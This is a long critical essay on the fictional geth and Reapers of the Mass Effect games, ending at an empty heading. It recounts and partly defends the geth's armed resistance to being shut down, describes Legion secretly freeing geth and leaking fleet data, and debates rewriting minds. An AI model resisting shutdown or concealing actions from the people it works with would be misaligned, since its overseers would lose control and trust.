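# Mass Effect's geth, Reapers and the cycle of conflict between synthetic and organic life

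## The trilogy, its setting and its rules about AI

*Mass Effect* is a trilogy of science-fiction role-playing games that the Canadian studio BioWare released between 2007 and 2012. The player controls Commander Shepard, a human officer, in a galaxy with two conflicts between synthetic and organic life. The smaller began about three centuries before the games, when the geth, machines that a species called the quarians had made as labourers, drove their makers off their homeworld, Rannoch. In the larger and far older conflict, a fleet of sentient starships called the Reapers enters the galaxy roughly every 50,000 years and kills every civilization that has learned to travel between the stars. At the end of the third game, the intelligence that controls the Reapers says it does this because created minds always turn on their creators. The same game lets some players make peace between the geth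 and the quarians, so it is an open question whether the series presents machine uprisings as inevitable.

The games call evolved biological life "organic" and built life "synthetic".

### The story in three games

The trilogy takes place in the 2180s. In 2148, humans found alien technology on Mars that led them to the mass relays, enormous devices that send ships across the galaxy almost instantly. Most people believe that the relays were built by the Protheans, a species that vanished 50,000 years earlier. They also credit the Protheans with the Citadel, a vast space station where the galaxy's governments meet. The Citadel Council sits there, with one member each from the asari, the salarians and the turians. The Mass Effect Wiki's *Citadel Council*, an article in a fan-run encyclopedia, describes an executive committee with no official power over other species' independent governments,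 but whose decisions carry weight because no single member species can defy the rest. Species with an embassy on the Citadel accept its conventions. The Council's secret work is handled by the Spectres, agents who answer only to the Council.

In *Mass Effect* (2007), the geth leave their own region of space for the first time since the war and attack a human colony. Tali'Zorah, a young quarian engineer, has recovered a recording from a geth memory core that links the attack to Saren Arterius, the Council's best Spectre. The Council makes Shepard the first human Spectre and sends Shepard after Saren. Saren is serving Sovereign, a Reaper that has gradually taken over his mind, which the games call indoctrination. The attacking geth also follow Sovereign. Shepard learns that the Reapers, not the Protheans, built the relays and the Citadel, and that they plan to return through the Citadel. Sovereign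 dies in a battle there. The Council then convinces itself that Sovereign was a geth ship and that Saren made up the Reapers, so it blames the geth for what Sovereign did.

*Mass Effect 2* (2010) opens with Shepard's death. Cerberus, a human-supremacist group that the Council regards as terrorist, spends two years rebuilding Shepard and then sends the commander after the Collectors, who are abducting whole human colonies. The Reapers made the Collectors from the Protheans, and the Collectors are turning the colonists into raw material for a new Reaper. Legion, a geth who can join Shepard's crew, explains that only a minority of geth, the heretics, ever followed Sovereign, and that Shepard had been fighting these heretics. Shepard's new ship also carries an artificial intelligence called EDI, which Cerberus built with little regard for Council law.

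The Reapers arrive in *Mass Effect 3* (2012) and overrun Earth. Shepard spends most of the game collecting allies, which means settling old quarrels first. The krogan, a warlike species, want a cure for the genophage, a bioweapon that the salarians designed and the turians used to cut krogan births. The quarians want to take Rannoch back from the geth, and that conflict ends with one side destroying the other or, for some players, with a truce. The allies also build the Crucible, a weapon that nobody fully understands. Its design has been passed down through many cycles, the periods between Reaper harvests, and it lacks one component, the Catalyst. On the Citadel, Shepard meets an artificial intelligence in the shape of a child, which says that it is the Catalyst and that it created the Reapers to stop synthetic life from wiping out organic life. It offers up to three ways to fire the Crucible: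 destroy all synthetic life, take control of the Reapers, or merge organic and synthetic life.

### Choices that carry over

Players see different versions of the story. At the start of the second and third games, a player can load the finished save file from the previous game, which carries over who survived and what Shepard decided. Near the end of the first game, Shepard either sacrifices human ships to rescue the Council or holds them back for the attack on Sovereign. If the councillors die, a new Council under a human chairman replaces them and refuses to meet Shepard in the second game.

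Several choices that carry over between games concern the geth. In the first game, Shepard can find data on how the geth have developed since the war, and can give Tali a copy or refuse because the files are classified. If she received it, she can say two years later that it completed her Pilgrimage, the quarian rite of adulthood, and she trusts Shepard more for it. Her treason trial in the second game can end in exile, which determines whether she enters the third as an admiral or as an adviser whom the quarians keep out of sight. The player can also sell the inactive Legion to Cerberus or never switch it on. In either case, a program that the Mass Effect Wiki lists as the Geth VI replaces Legion in the third game. It fills Legion's role in the plot but cannot bring about the truce. According to the wiki, the truce requires Legion to be alive and Shepard to be able to persuade the quarians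 to hold their fire. Arguments that cite peace on Rannoch therefore rely on an outcome that some saved games cannot reach.

The writers fixed certain story arcs in advance so that every playthrough of the third game would share some events, including the meeting with the Catalyst. The number of options the Catalyst offers depends on a score called Effective Military Strength, which rises as Shepard gathers allies and resources.

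Most conversations also offer a diplomatic Paragon reply and an intimidating Renegade reply. The two differ in manner more than in morality, since Shepard is trying to save the galaxy either way. The replies earn points, and enough points unlock further options, including some that settle disputes ordinary replies would not. Nardi (2025), in *Bioware's Mass Effect, by Jerome Winter*, a review of a scholarly book on the trilogy, reports that Winter cites BioWare data in which 92% of players chose Paragon options. In 2020, John Ebenger, a cinematic designer on the series, put the Renegade share at about 8%. Both figures come from the studio, with no method given. If they are roughly right, most players reached the Catalyst after three games of preferring diplomacy.

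### Virtual and artificial intelligence

The law in Mass Effect distinguishes between two kinds of thinking software, both defined in the codex, an in-game encyclopedia that fans have transcribed on the Mass Effect Wiki. A virtual intelligence, or VI, is advanced interface software. It can hold a natural conversation, display a personality and convincingly imitate sentience, but it is not self-aware and can neither learn nor act independently. VIs run home computers, filter calls and search the galaxy's version of the internet, and any software shop sells them. The law forbids VIs that imitate a living person, but copies of famous historical figures are common.

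In Mass Effect, an artificial intelligence, or AI, is a self-aware computing system that learns and makes its own decisions. Building one takes adaptive code, a long and costly education, and a quantum computer called a "blue box". The box ties the AI to one piece of hardware, so nobody can send it over a network. Loading its files into a second box produces a different personality, since no two boxes behave identically.

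The geth fit this account badly. They are networked programs that move between robot bodies and become more intelligent as more of them link up, which is close to what an AI cannot do under the blue-box rule. The codex still calls them AIs. So in practice the two categories differ in self-awareness and the capacity to learn and act alone, whatever the hardware.

The legal distinction between VIs and AIs is awkward to enforce, because if a good VI imitates sentience convincingly, an inspector cannot tell it from an illegal AI by talking to it. In the wider fiction, according to the Mass Effect Wiki's *Artificial Intelligence*, researchers used operating data from an experimental human-built AI called "Eliza" for comparative tests, which became the basis of a "supposedly working" AI detector. A VI might also become an AI so gradually that no single day marks the change, and something like this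 happened to the geth.

### The Council's restrictions on AI

The codex describes AIs as "technically illegal" in Citadel space. The system works more like licensing with heavy penalties than a total ban. By 2183 the Citadel had licensed four corporations to develop AI for research. In 2165 the Council fined and publicly censured the Systems Alliance, the human government, for secret, unauthorized AI research at a station called Sidon. Drew Karpyshyn's novel *Mass Effect: Revelation* tells that story, and much of its plot, according to the Mass Effect Wiki, concerns the galaxy's views on AI. The novel came out in May 2007, six months before the first game, so the theme dates from the franchise's first published text.

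People in the setting usually cite the geth as the reason for the rules against AI. The quarians built the geth as servants, but the geth developed minds and won the war that followed. Tali adds a more general argument in the first game. She says synthetics do not share the needs or drives of biological creatures, so they gain nothing from trading goods or information with them and therefore have no reason to keep them alive. The last step does not follow, because having no use for someone is as much a reason to ignore them as to kill them. Tali herself uses the argument to explain why the geth isolated themselves after the war.

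Some characters reject the restrictions. Advocacy groups hold that an AI is a living, conscious being with the same rights as an organic, and that the word "artificial" is prejudiced. A rogue AI that Shepard finds on the Citadel reverses the usual fear, saying that "all organics must destroy or control synthetic life forms". The *Citadel* expansion of 2013 gives this claim some support. It includes an archive recording from 1896, just after the geth war, in which three armed officers corner three unarmed robots that house the last AIs on the station. One robot protests that the killing is unlawful because nobody has yet heard their appeal. An officer answers that the Council will never overturn its own edict, and the officers shoot all three, though nothing in the scene suggests that these AIs had harmed anyone.

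The sources disagree about when the restrictions began. The codex entry on the geth, which appears in the Mass Effect Wiki's *File:Keepers Codex*, traces the "legal, systematic repression" of AIs to the example of the war, and the wiki's history of the Council also dates the restrictive laws to after the war. However, the wiki's article on AI says that the worry is older than the first sentient geth. Both accounts could be right if the war confirmed an existing fear of AI and an earlier, looser rule became strict after 1895. Some rule must have existed before the war, because the quarians designed the geth to stay just within it, and the recording implies that AIs were still living on the Citadel until 1896.

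### Versions of the text and who wrote them

BioWare revised the end of the story after publishing it, so a quotation from the Catalyst needs a date.

| Date | Release | What it adds about machines |
|---|---|---|
| November 2007 | *Mass Effect* | The geth as enemies, the AI laws, Sovereign |
| January 2010 | *Mass Effect 2* | Legion and the heretics, EDI |
| March 2012 | *Mass Effect 3* | The war for Rannoch, the Catalyst, three endings |
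| June 2012 | Extended Cut (free) | A longer talk with the Catalyst, epilogues, a fourth ending in which Shepard refuses |
| August 2012 | *Leviathan* (paid expansion) | The species that built the Catalyst |
| May 2021 | *Legendary Edition* | A remaster of all three games, with the 2012 additions |

BioWare expanded the Catalyst's reasoning after *Mass Effect 3* came out in March 2012. In the original release, the Catalyst states its rule about creators and created but offers almost no history to support it. The Extended Cut, made in response to complaints about the ending, lets Shepard ask who built the Catalyst and why. *Leviathan* then introduces the builders, who give their own account of the wars that worried them. Critics writing in the spring of 2012 were therefore attacking a less developed argument than the one players meet today. No sequel has settled which ending took place. *Mass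 Effect: Andromeda* (2017) follows colonists who left the galaxy before the Reaper war ended, and BioWare closed in 2026 with a further game unfinished.

Casey Hudson created the series and directed all three games. The SF Encyclopedia's *Karpyshyn, Drew* credits Karpyshyn as lead writer of the first two games; Mac Walters was co-lead writer on the second and sole lead writer on the third. By then Karpyshyn had moved to another BioWare project, *Star Wars: The Old Republic*, and Kotaku Australia reported after the Extended Cut came out that he had not yet played the finale. Hudson and Walters began the third game with a short document of its main plot points, then assigned individual characters and story arcs to the rest of the team.

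Several writers worked on the geth. Chris L'Etoile, the team's expert on the setting, wrote codex text for the first game and wrote Legion in the second. The BioWare writer Hepler, in *Mass Effect Codex, Galaxy Map, and Item Descriptions*, recalls taking over L'Etoile's codex work late in the second game's development, and later wrote EDI for the third. Trick Weekes, credited in the games as Patrick Weekes, wrote Tali and Legion in the third game, and therefore much of the Rannoch story. In early drafts, the first game's villains were an alien species, the batarians, but the developers replaced them with the geth to sharpen the conflict between humans and machines. They then planned to give the geth a minor role in the sequels, but kept them because players liked them, so the more sympathetic geth of the later games owe much to audience response.

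In an interview for the Museum of Flight's *The Science of Mass Effect*, Walters said that science fiction should present a dilemma, show some of its sides and leave the audience to think, rather than supply the answer. Most of the trilogy's material on the geth does this. The Catalyst's speech, in the game where Walters was sole lead writer, comes much closer to giving an answer.

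## How the war between the quarians and the geth began

The quarians built the geth in the middle of the nineteenth century, by Earth's calendar, for labour and war. In Khelish, the quarian language, "geth" means "servant of the people". Within a few decades the geth had become conscious, and the quarians had tried and failed to destroy them. The geth call the resulting conflict the Morning War. Each game in the trilogy tells how the war began, and the accounts become more favourable to the geth with each game.

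### From labour machines to minds

The first geth were no more capable than any legal VI. According to the Mass Effect Wiki's *Quarians*, the quarians then gradually improved them so they could do harder jobs.

Networking was the most important change. According to the codex, as transcribed on the Mass Effect Wiki, the early geth were comparable to ordinary security robots and were meant to reason at the level of a trainable animal. Each robot ran programs that learned from experience and could exchange data over a local wireless link. Three robots linked into a single mind did many tasks more efficiently than three working separately, so the geth used these links more and more. Eventually the networks had enough combined processing power to become conscious. A geth on its own remained simple, so an inspector who examined just one would probably have found it legal.

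The same codex entry calls it "misleading" to cite the geth as proof of the extreme risk of AI development, because most AI researchers design hardware and software to be conscious, whereas nobody intended the geth to be. This is a fair defence of researchers who know what they are building, but it is less reassuring about everyone else, since a ban on building AIs does little about minds that develop inside legal machines.

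Another codex entry, on quarian religion, suggests that the creation of the geth was less of an accident. The quarians once worshipped their ancestors, and later stored the personalities of the elderly as VIs in a central databank. They knew these recordings were not conscious, and began "exhaustive research" into artificial intelligence to make them so. The entry discusses the geth immediately afterwards, which implies that this research produced them. Both entries could be true if some quarians studied AI while others upgraded the labourers. But if the religious account is right, quarian engineers cannot have thought a conscious machine was impossible.

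The crisis came when a geth asked its overseer about the nature of its existence. Hamer quotes the famous wording, "Does this unit have a soul?", in *Mass Effect, Personal Identity, and Genocide*. The quarian government panicked and ordered all geth terminated immediately, hoping to prevent a revolution. The geth resisted, the fighting spread across the planet, and the surviving quarians fled. The Council refused to help them and then took away their embassy to punish their carelessness. A treaty also forbade attacks on the geth, to avoid provoking them. Since then, the quarians have lived on the Migrant Fleet, which has about 50,000 ships.

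The dates are uncertain. The wiki converts a date in the quarian calendar to about 1858 and places the creation of the geth in the same decade. Game Rant's *Mass Effect Quarian Geth War Explained* dates the geth's first questions about souls to 1873, and the Citadel's last AIs were killed in 1896, just after the war. If all three dates are right, the geth may have been asking such questions for about twenty years before the war ended.

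### Three accounts of the outbreak

In the first game, Tali tells Shepard why her people made the geth and how the war started. According to the Mass Effect Wiki's summary of the conversation, she says the quarians struck first, to stop the geth before a war could begin, and underestimated how far the geth had developed. Shepard can reply that this was attempted genocide against another sentient species. Tali was born in 2161, more than two and a half centuries after these events, and grew up on the fleet among the descendants of the losing side. She has reason to favour the quarians, so her admission that they attacked first is strong evidence.

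In the second game, if Shepard asks, Legion plays an audio recording from the geth's shared memory in which an early geth haltingly asks its quarian owner whether it has a soul. Tali had already mentioned this event. According to the Mass Effect Wiki, Legion adds that other geth had asked the question before, and that this was only the first time it frightened the quarians. Tali's account makes the question seem like the first sign of a new danger, but if Legion is right, the geth had asked it before without starting a war, and the quarians' fear was new.

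The third game adds video logs from before and during the Morning War. Shepard can watch them in a geth server while the quarians are attacking Rannoch, with Legion explaining them. The mission is optional, so a player can settle the conflict without seeing this evidence. Game Rant reconstructs the order of events from the geth's records. The quarians first began to dismantle the geth, and to their surprise many geth obeyed and let themselves be taken apart. The quarians wanted a faster method and started shooting. Geth picked up weapons and fired back only after that. Giant Bomb, a games database, gives much the same order, with a failed attempt to disable the geth followed by quarian gunfire and then geth resistance.

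The logs also show that the quarians were divided. Many opposed the termination order, and some defended the geth because they believed the quarians had created life and had no right to destroy it. The government forced owners to hand over their geth or terminate them. It declared martial law and detained or killed an unknown number of sympathizers. The Robot Supremacy Wiki's *Morning War*, another fan-written page, says they were declared enemies of the state. Some geth protected these quarians. The fleet later forgot the sympathizers, so Tali could hardly have told Shepard about them, but the geth remember them as martyrs.

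The third account calls for some caution because the footage comes from a geth archive, and Legion, itself a geth, explains it while the quarians are trying to wipe out its people. Legion also hides from Shepard that it is using the mission to free other geth from the server, because it does not trust Shepard's allies. A sceptical player might therefore doubt how many geth submitted to being dismantled. It is much harder to doubt that the quarians attacked first, because they also do so in Tali's account and the codex.

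### Whether "rebellion" is the right word

People in the setting often call the war a rebellion or a revolt. A rebellion is organized resistance by people who want to end an authority's rule over them. Self-defence is using only the force needed to stop an attack that is under way or about to begin. A pre-emptive attack is a first strike against an enemy who seems about to strike.

The quarians saw their termination order as pre-emptive, but it barely fits the term, because pre-emption requires an attack to be close. Writers on the ethics of war usually call a strike against a more distant danger "preventive" and find it much harder to justify. According to the gaming wiki Fextralife, the quarians tried to shut the geth down "before they could conceive a revolt". If that is accurate, the geth had no attack planned for the quarians to pre-empt.

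The geth's first shots were a clear case of self-defence. The quarians were already destroying geth and meant to destroy all of them, and the government that might have protected the geth had given the order. This is complicated by records of the war which, according to the codex, suggest that the geth have no concept of self-preservation. They did not flinch from gunfire, and they gave up thousands of robot bodies in assaults on quarian positions because they had copied the memories elsewhere. But a program with a copy loses little when it loses a body, whereas the quarians wanted to leave no geth running anywhere. The geth could be indifferent to losing bodies and still fight to prevent their extermination.

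Ephraim Belnap's essay *Mass Effect - Where The Geth Come From* defends the word "rebellion" from the geth's side. Belnap compares the geth to enslaved people who rose against their owners, especially Africans enslaved in the Atlantic trade. In both cases, the owners had an interest in denying that those they owned were persons, and Belnap points to a senior quarian who describes the geth as appliances to be switched off. The comparison fits the geth's position well, since the quarians owned them and could scrap them at will.

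"Rebellion" describes the end of the war, when the geth had overthrown their makers and held their planets, better than it describes the outbreak. Slave revolts generally start when enslaved people decide to resist, but no geth in the three accounts demands freedom or plans an attack before the shutdown begins. Many kept obeying while the quarians dismantled them. Calling the whole war a rebellion wrongly suggests that the geth started it. But calling everything the geth did afterwards "self-defence" would be too generous.

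### The case against the geth

The strongest evidence against the geth is the number of dead. The wiki puts quarian deaths in the billions. Game Rant says 17 million survived, but the codex gives that figure for the fleet's population in the 2180s, and the number who escaped is unknown. Quarian law limits births to keep the population steady, so the number who escaped may have been close to 17 million. If it was, the war killed more than 99% of all quarians, even if "billions" means only two billion.

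Stopping an attack could hardly require so many deaths. The dead must have included children and many other people who had never harmed a geth. The quarian government killed some of its own citizens, but nothing suggests that they were more than a small part of the total. The later deaths are harder to excuse because the geth had protected friendly quarians early in the war, so they could tell at least some quarians apart from their attackers.

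How billions of quarians died is much less clear than how the war started. The geth would bear most of the blame if they massacred civilians, but the blame would be more widely shared if many quarians starved because the machines that had done their work were now fighting them. The games allow either explanation, and a defence of the geth based only on who fired first ignores most of the war.

The geth also destroyed the ancestor databanks when they took over. The quarians lost a store of wisdom they had treated as sacred, though destroying the recordings was not killing in the ordinary sense, because they were not conscious.

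According to the codex, no organic ship that entered geth territory between the war and Sovereign's arrival ever returned. The heretics, the minority of geth who joined the Reapers and whom players sometimes blame for geth violence, do not account for these losses. They split off only when Saren approached the geth aboard Sovereign, so for nearly three centuries the geth guarding the border were the same society to which Legion belongs. Intruders were still in danger in 2185, when a geth patrol found Tali's research party on the planet Haestrom and killed most of the marines protecting it.

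The geth's defenders can reply that the geth let the remaining quarians go. The geth stopped pursuing the fleeing ships once they were far enough away to no longer seem a threat. The codex describes the original fleet as freighters, shuttles and industrial vessels with "the odd warship", which a force that had just won a planetary war could probably have destroyed. So by the end the geth were not trying to exterminate their makers, though this is much weaker evidence of what they intended while billions of quarians were dying.

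For three centuries afterwards, the geth stayed in their own region and attacked nobody outside it, but no crew that visited them came back. This was consistent with a wish to be left alone, and they had some reason for that wish, since the quarians never gave up hope of retaking Rannoch. With no survivors, nobody can say whether the geth gave warnings first. Still, outsiders tried to make contact and failed, and a government that let no visitor return for so long would not normally get the benefit of the doubt.

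The condition of Rannoch is better evidence of how the geth came to regard their makers. Game Rant reports that they preserved many quarian buildings as a kind of memorial. The third game's artists left old battle damage out of the planet's scenery to show that the geth had looked after it. The geth had little practical use for any of this, since their programs can run on almost any hardware and gather on enormous space stations between tasks. Their care for the buildings therefore suggests respect for the quarians and perhaps regret. The games do not explain why the geth saved this part of quarian culture but destroyed the quarians' databanks.

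Overall, the evidence indicates that the quarian government was to blame for starting the war. The geth bear much of the blame for how far it went, but the games leave out the facts needed to determine exactly how much.

### How fear of an uprising helped to cause one

The Robot Supremacy Wiki argues that the quarians' strike only hastened what they wanted to prevent. That wording assumes an uprising was coming anyway. The three accounts allow the stronger conclusion that the strike may have caused an uprising that would not otherwise have happened.

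Geth that obeyed the termination order were shut down, so the longer the quarians kept going, the more the surviving geth consisted of those that had refused. The geth also shared memories across their network, so the rest could learn what the quarians had done to one of them. Because geth are more intelligent when linked, those that joined together to survive became a more capable enemy. The quarians had badly underestimated the network they had built.

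The quarians may also have depended on the geth for defence. Hamer argues that they lost because their military consisted almost entirely of geth. The codex partly supports this by describing the geth as tools of "labor and war", but according to the Robot Supremacy Wiki, they were unsuited to combat at first and built better bodies for it as the war went on. If Hamer is right, the quarian government gave its own army a reason to fight it and had few other soldiers.

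The quarians had reason to fear the geth. Their society relied on machines that were beginning to think about their own condition, and people who own thinking beings can expect resistance sooner or later. If the quarians were never going to free the geth, a war might have come later, against a larger and more intelligent network. They also had a legal worry, because the geth had become the kind of machine that the Council restricted. The Council eventually punished the quarians for it. A government in that position might well prefer to get rid of the geth quickly.

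The centuries of geth isolation do not prove that the quarians' fear was mistaken, because free geth with their own territory had less reason to fight the quarians than enslaved geth would have had. The games never show what would have happened if the quarians had waited or had offered the geth some kind of freedom.

The quarians had evidence that they could safely wait. If Legion is right, they had heard the question about souls before and nothing terrible had followed. Many of their citizens opposed the order, and some concluded at the time that the geth were alive. The best evidence came after the dismantling began, because machines that were about to revolt would hardly have let their owners take them apart. This obedience surprised the quarians, who could have stopped at that point but started shooting instead.

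The quarians' thinking about the geth was also contradictory. They feared that the geth would resent their servitude, which makes sense only if the geth had something like a mind, and destroying such a machine requires a much stronger justification than switching off a tool. A quarian could have replied that the geth were malfunctioning, since a faulty machine can be dangerous without resenting anybody. But a malfunction would have called for inspection and repair before destroying every unit on the planet.

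Nearly three centuries later, the quarians still disagree about what went wrong. Some see their exile as punishment for abandoning the old religion and venerating recordings they had made themselves. Others think their people's own actions caused the disaster, without any divine involvement. According to the codex, every quarian would blame the loss of Rannoch on quarian hubris, but that could mean the arrogance of creating the geth or of thinking they could safely destroy them. Quarians who regret only creating the geth have no reason to avoid attacking them again. In 2186, with new weapons against the geth, the quarian admirals voted for a second attack.

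## How the geth think, and the choice to rewrite the heretics

In *Mass Effect 2*, a geth explains for the first time how its people think. Until then, Shepard knows the geth mostly as hostile robots, but the geth are software, and the robots are only the bodies they run in.

A geth is a program too simple to achieve much alone. The entertainment site CBR explains that many geth share one robot, called a platform, to function like a person. Most platforms carry about a hundred programs, but Legion's carries 1,183. According to the Mass Effect Wiki, this allows it to speak and to work far from other geth.

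Geth programs move between platforms and spend most of their time in servers, so a platform is more like a vehicle than a body. Legion calls itself "a terminal of the geth". TV Tropes, a fan-written encyclopedia of storytelling devices, points out that Legion's point of view will merge into the rest of the geth once its programs move elsewhere.

Linked geth programs decide by consensus. They share their data, weigh it and act when they agree. The network has a common will only if the programs' separate judgements converge, whereas networked machines in science fiction more often have a hive mind, in which one will directs many bodies. Trick Weekes has said that the developers wanted an intelligence unlike either an organic mind or the usual fictional robot, which tends to think much as a person does. Legion finds single minds strange. It admires EDI for running a whole ship alone but wonders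 how she stays stable.

In *Mass Effect Retrospective 21*, the game critic Shamus (2015) argues that if geth programs run on the same hardware, take in the same data and start from the same priorities, any disagreement between them must be a bug. These assumptions are probably too strong. The early geth learned from experience, and a farm machine and a security robot would have learned different things. The third game offers rough evidence that experience changes how geth judge things. The Geth VI that replaces a dead Legion resembles it but remembers nothing of the previous three years, and TV Tropes describes it as less friendly, uninterested in Shepard's attempts to connect with it and unmoved by the possible death of the quarians.

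### Legion

The geth sent Legion to look for Shepard after the battle with Sovereign. Legion retraced Shepard's route from the first game through six named worlds and a dozen uncharted ones. On Eden Prime, the colony the heretics had attacked, human soldiers shot a hole in its chest. It eventually found the wreck of Shepard's ship and patched itself with a piece of the commander's old armour.

When Shepard asks why it used that armour, Legion says "There was a hole", and then, when pressed, "No data available". The wiki takes this as a sign that Legion, whose every action should come from calculation, made an irrational decision. Giant Bomb reports that the armour began as a joke sketch at BioWare, so the writers had to find a meaning for it afterwards. They never explain it, and Legion still maintains that geth understand anger in theory but do not feel it.

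When Shepard first asks Legion for its name, it answers "Geth". EDI then quotes a line about a possessed man in the Gospel of Mark, "My name is Legion: for we are many," which gives Legion its name. In an expansion to the second game, Shepard can read a file on Legion's hobbies. Much of it is a joke about Legion being an expert at shooting games but rated "Hopeless" in a dating simulation. The file also shows that Legion bought a game about the Eden Prime attack and never played it, apparently just to make a large donation to the colony.

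Legion remains loyal to the geth while it serves with Shepard. Tali can catch it preparing to send them data about the quarian fleet, because it knows quarians have been testing weapons on geth and expects an attack. A persuasive Shepard can get Legion to stop for the sake of "unit cohesion", and Tali then offers it some unclassified data. The quarians did attack the following year.

### What the geth wanted, and why some of them left

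Because geth become more intelligent as they link up, their main goal was to link up completely. They were building a huge structure, similar to a Dyson sphere (a shell around a star that captures its energy), to hold every geth program at once. Kidadl's *34 Mass Effect Quotes From The Military Science Fiction Franchise* quotes Legion as saying that the Old Machines, the geth name for the Reapers, offered the geth "a shortcut to our objective". The geth refused because they wanted to build their own future.

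According to TV Tropes, the geth refused Reaper technology because they thought a shortcut would keep them from learning what they would have learned along the way. The refusal was also prudent, since the other species already depended on Reaper technology in the relays and the Citadel. In the third game, however, the geth accepted Reaper code while the quarians were attacking them.

Sovereign promised the geth a Reaper body into which they could all upload themselves, in return for their help against organic life. This was close to what the geth already wanted. The two factions had much the same goal, but disagreed about whether to accept it from Sovereign and what to do in return.

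Most geth turned Saren and Sovereign down. A codex entry that appears in Gamicus' *Geth*, a page on another fan-run wiki, estimates that the geth who fought in the first game were a small part of geth military and economic power, perhaps as little as 5%. This is an outsider's guess from conversations with Legion, and it seems to measure strength more than numbers. The heretics were a minority of the geth population, but how small a minority is uncertain.

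The geth majority let the heretics leave. They believe that all life has a right to determine its own future, which has to include the freedom to choose badly. They had also settled their earlier disagreements peacefully. But organics suffered for this tolerance when the heretics attacked them. The word "heretics" is itself less tolerant than the decision to let them leave. The codex notes that Legion could have said "dissenters" or "rebels", and that its choice of word implies an accepted geth philosophy that Saren's followers had violated.

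Both groups of geth had the same makers, remembered the same war and heard the same offer, but most geth declined to attack organic life. Being synthetic therefore cannot be enough to explain why the heretics accepted, which makes the split important evidence about machine uprisings.

### The virus and the vote

By 2185 the heretics want the rest of the geth to join them. They have adapted a Reaper virus that would make the other geth share their conclusions, and they keep it on a space station more than 15 kilometres long. "A House Divided", a mission by Chris L'Etoile, begins as an operation to blow up the station.

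Legion explains the virus with an example. An equation whose result is 1.33382 will instead return 1.33381. "This changes the result of all higher processes," it says. "We will reach different conclusions." According to the Mass Effect Wiki, which records these lines, they refer to a real fault in Intel's Pentium processor that caused slightly wrong answers to some divisions.

Legion's two figures differ by about one part in 133,000, which would usually make no difference. It could matter if later calculations compounded the error, or if it tipped a very close judgement. Even then, it would not reliably produce one particular belief, such as that geth should follow the Reapers. Presumably the virus makes many changes in carefully chosen places, and Legion is simplifying for a human. The infected geth would probably notice nothing, because they would reason correctly from a false figure, and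 any geth they compared results with would have the same one.

On the station, Legion tells Shepard that it could instead modify the virus and use it on the heretics, who would then rejoin the main body of geth. Shepard can ask several times which option Legion prefers but never gets an answer. RPG Site's *Should you rewrite or kill the Geth heretics* contrasts this with the other squad members, who often have a single clear goal. Legion asks, "Why can we no longer understand each other?" outside the servers that hold the heretics' memories.

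Legion finally reports that 573 of its programs favour rewriting the heretics and 571 favour destroying them. That leaves 39 of its 1,183 programs unaccounted for. The wiki suggests that the missing programs may be too basic to take part, or may be undecided. If all 1,183 count, neither side has the 592 votes needed for a majority, so the result does not show whether geth require more than a majority before they act. Legion leaves the decision to Shepard because Shepard has fought the heretics.

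If Shepard rewrites the heretics, the station sends out an electromagnetic pulse that changes every heretic it reaches. If Shepard destroys them, Legion sets off the antimatter in the station's core, which kills everyone on board but leaves heretics elsewhere. Rewriting strengthens the geth fleet in the third game by 150 points and weakens the quarians by the same amount, while destroying does the reverse. The game treats rewriting as the Paragon choice and destroying as the Renegade one, and many players complained that these labels should be swapped.

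### A belief or an error

Rewriting the heretics is easier to defend if something has damaged their reasoning. Shamus (2011), in *Spoiler Warning S4E47*, complained that the game attributed the schism to a rounding error, when a difference in values would have been more interesting. In his version, all geth would agree on how likely organics were to attack them. Some would find the risk intolerable and side with Sovereign, while others would accept it because they cared more about letting other species choose for themselves.

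Several readers replied that he had misunderstood Legion. They said that the virus would cause the error, and that the heretics had left long before anyone used it. One reader recalled Legion comparing the two sides to someone who says that one is less than two and someone who says that two is less than three. Both are right, but they start from different truths.

The readers have the stronger argument, although Legion's wording is ambiguous. Elsewhere it says that Nazara, its name for Sovereign, "corrupted the heretics", which could mean that Sovereign persuaded them or tampered with them. In *Spoiler Warning S4E48*, published the next day, Shamus (2011) accepted that the answer matters. If Sovereign had hacked the heretics, he wrote, the virus would be more like a software patch, and using it would be the right choice. But the codex says that they chose to follow Saren. Most geth were also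 able to refuse, and a Reaper that could hack geth at will would be unlikely to have stopped at a minority.

If the heretics reached their view through sound reasoning, the modified virus would introduce an error into that reasoning to make them agree with Legion's side.

### Killing or rewriting

The usual objection to rewriting the heretics is that they have not consented to it. In his 2015 essay, Shamus quotes the web series Extra Credits, which asks players to imagine losing their father's religion, or their belief in the worth of their own individuality, without knowing that someone had taken it. One of the trilogy's endings raises the same problem, because it changes all life without consent. But the heretics have not agreed to die either, so the objection supports killing them only if losing one's values is worse than death. Some people believe this, usually because they think a heretic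 with new values would be a different person with the old one's memories.

Shamus's own argument for killing concerns the geth who survive, and doesn't depend on that belief. War is so destructive that even bitter enemies sometimes avoid it, but rewriting an opponent takes almost no effort or sacrifice. The side that is losing a debate has the most reason to use the virus, so bad ideas would tend to replace good ones. Each use would also permanently prevent the geth from reaching some conclusions, making them less intelligent. Shamus therefore thinks that even war would be better. Legion provides some support when it says, in another line from Kidadl's collection, "Every point of view is useful, even those that are wrong", but it adds the condition that the geth can work out why somebody accepted the wrong view.

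This argument depends on the geth being able to use the virus again. Readers of Shamus's post thought Legion destroys it at the end of the mission. One expected the geth to develop defences, and another expected them to reinvent the virus eventually, in which case killing the heretics would only delay the problem.

One of the same readers argued for rewriting the heretics because, although their present minds will end either way, this lets them keep their memories and gives them a second chance. Other geth could then study those memories and learn how the heretics went wrong, which is the condition in Legion's remark. Blowing up the station would leave little to learn from. The number of deaths also matters. Shamus wrote of killing "a few thousand Geth", but a reader mentioned six million, and a station of that size could plausibly hold millions of programs.

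Rewriting the heretics is probably better than destroying them if it happens only once. But Shepard cannot ensure that, and the geth would be using the virus on their own dissenters the first time they had the chance. Shamus also saw a strong case for walking away, which the game does not allow. Removing the virus and leaving the heretics alone would have respected the geth's original decision to let them go, but would also have left them free to fight for the Reapers. Legion tells Shepard, "You cannot negotiate with them," but does not explain why geth who once debated everything can no longer do so.

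All these arguments rely on human ideas about death and freedom. If Shepard dismisses the crew's moral doubts about the mission, Legion replies that "treating every species like ones' own is racist", even when the comparison is well meant. Geth constantly share memories and adjust to one another, so they may find rewriting less of a violation than humans would. They may also find it worse, because for beings who can survive losing a body, the real horror might be to lose the mind and keep the body, as a reader of Shamus suggested. In *A Matter of Life and Geth*, Shamus (2011) goes further, arguing that an intelligent machine need not care whether it lives at all, though he thinks the geth obviously do.

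Geth standards do not settle the matter either, because Legion's programs considered the question and divided almost equally. Legion let Shepard decide, despite having warned Shepard against using human standards. If Legion dies before the third game, the Geth VI that replaces it cannot understand why Legion left the heretics' fate to an organic.

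## What peace between quarians and geth requires

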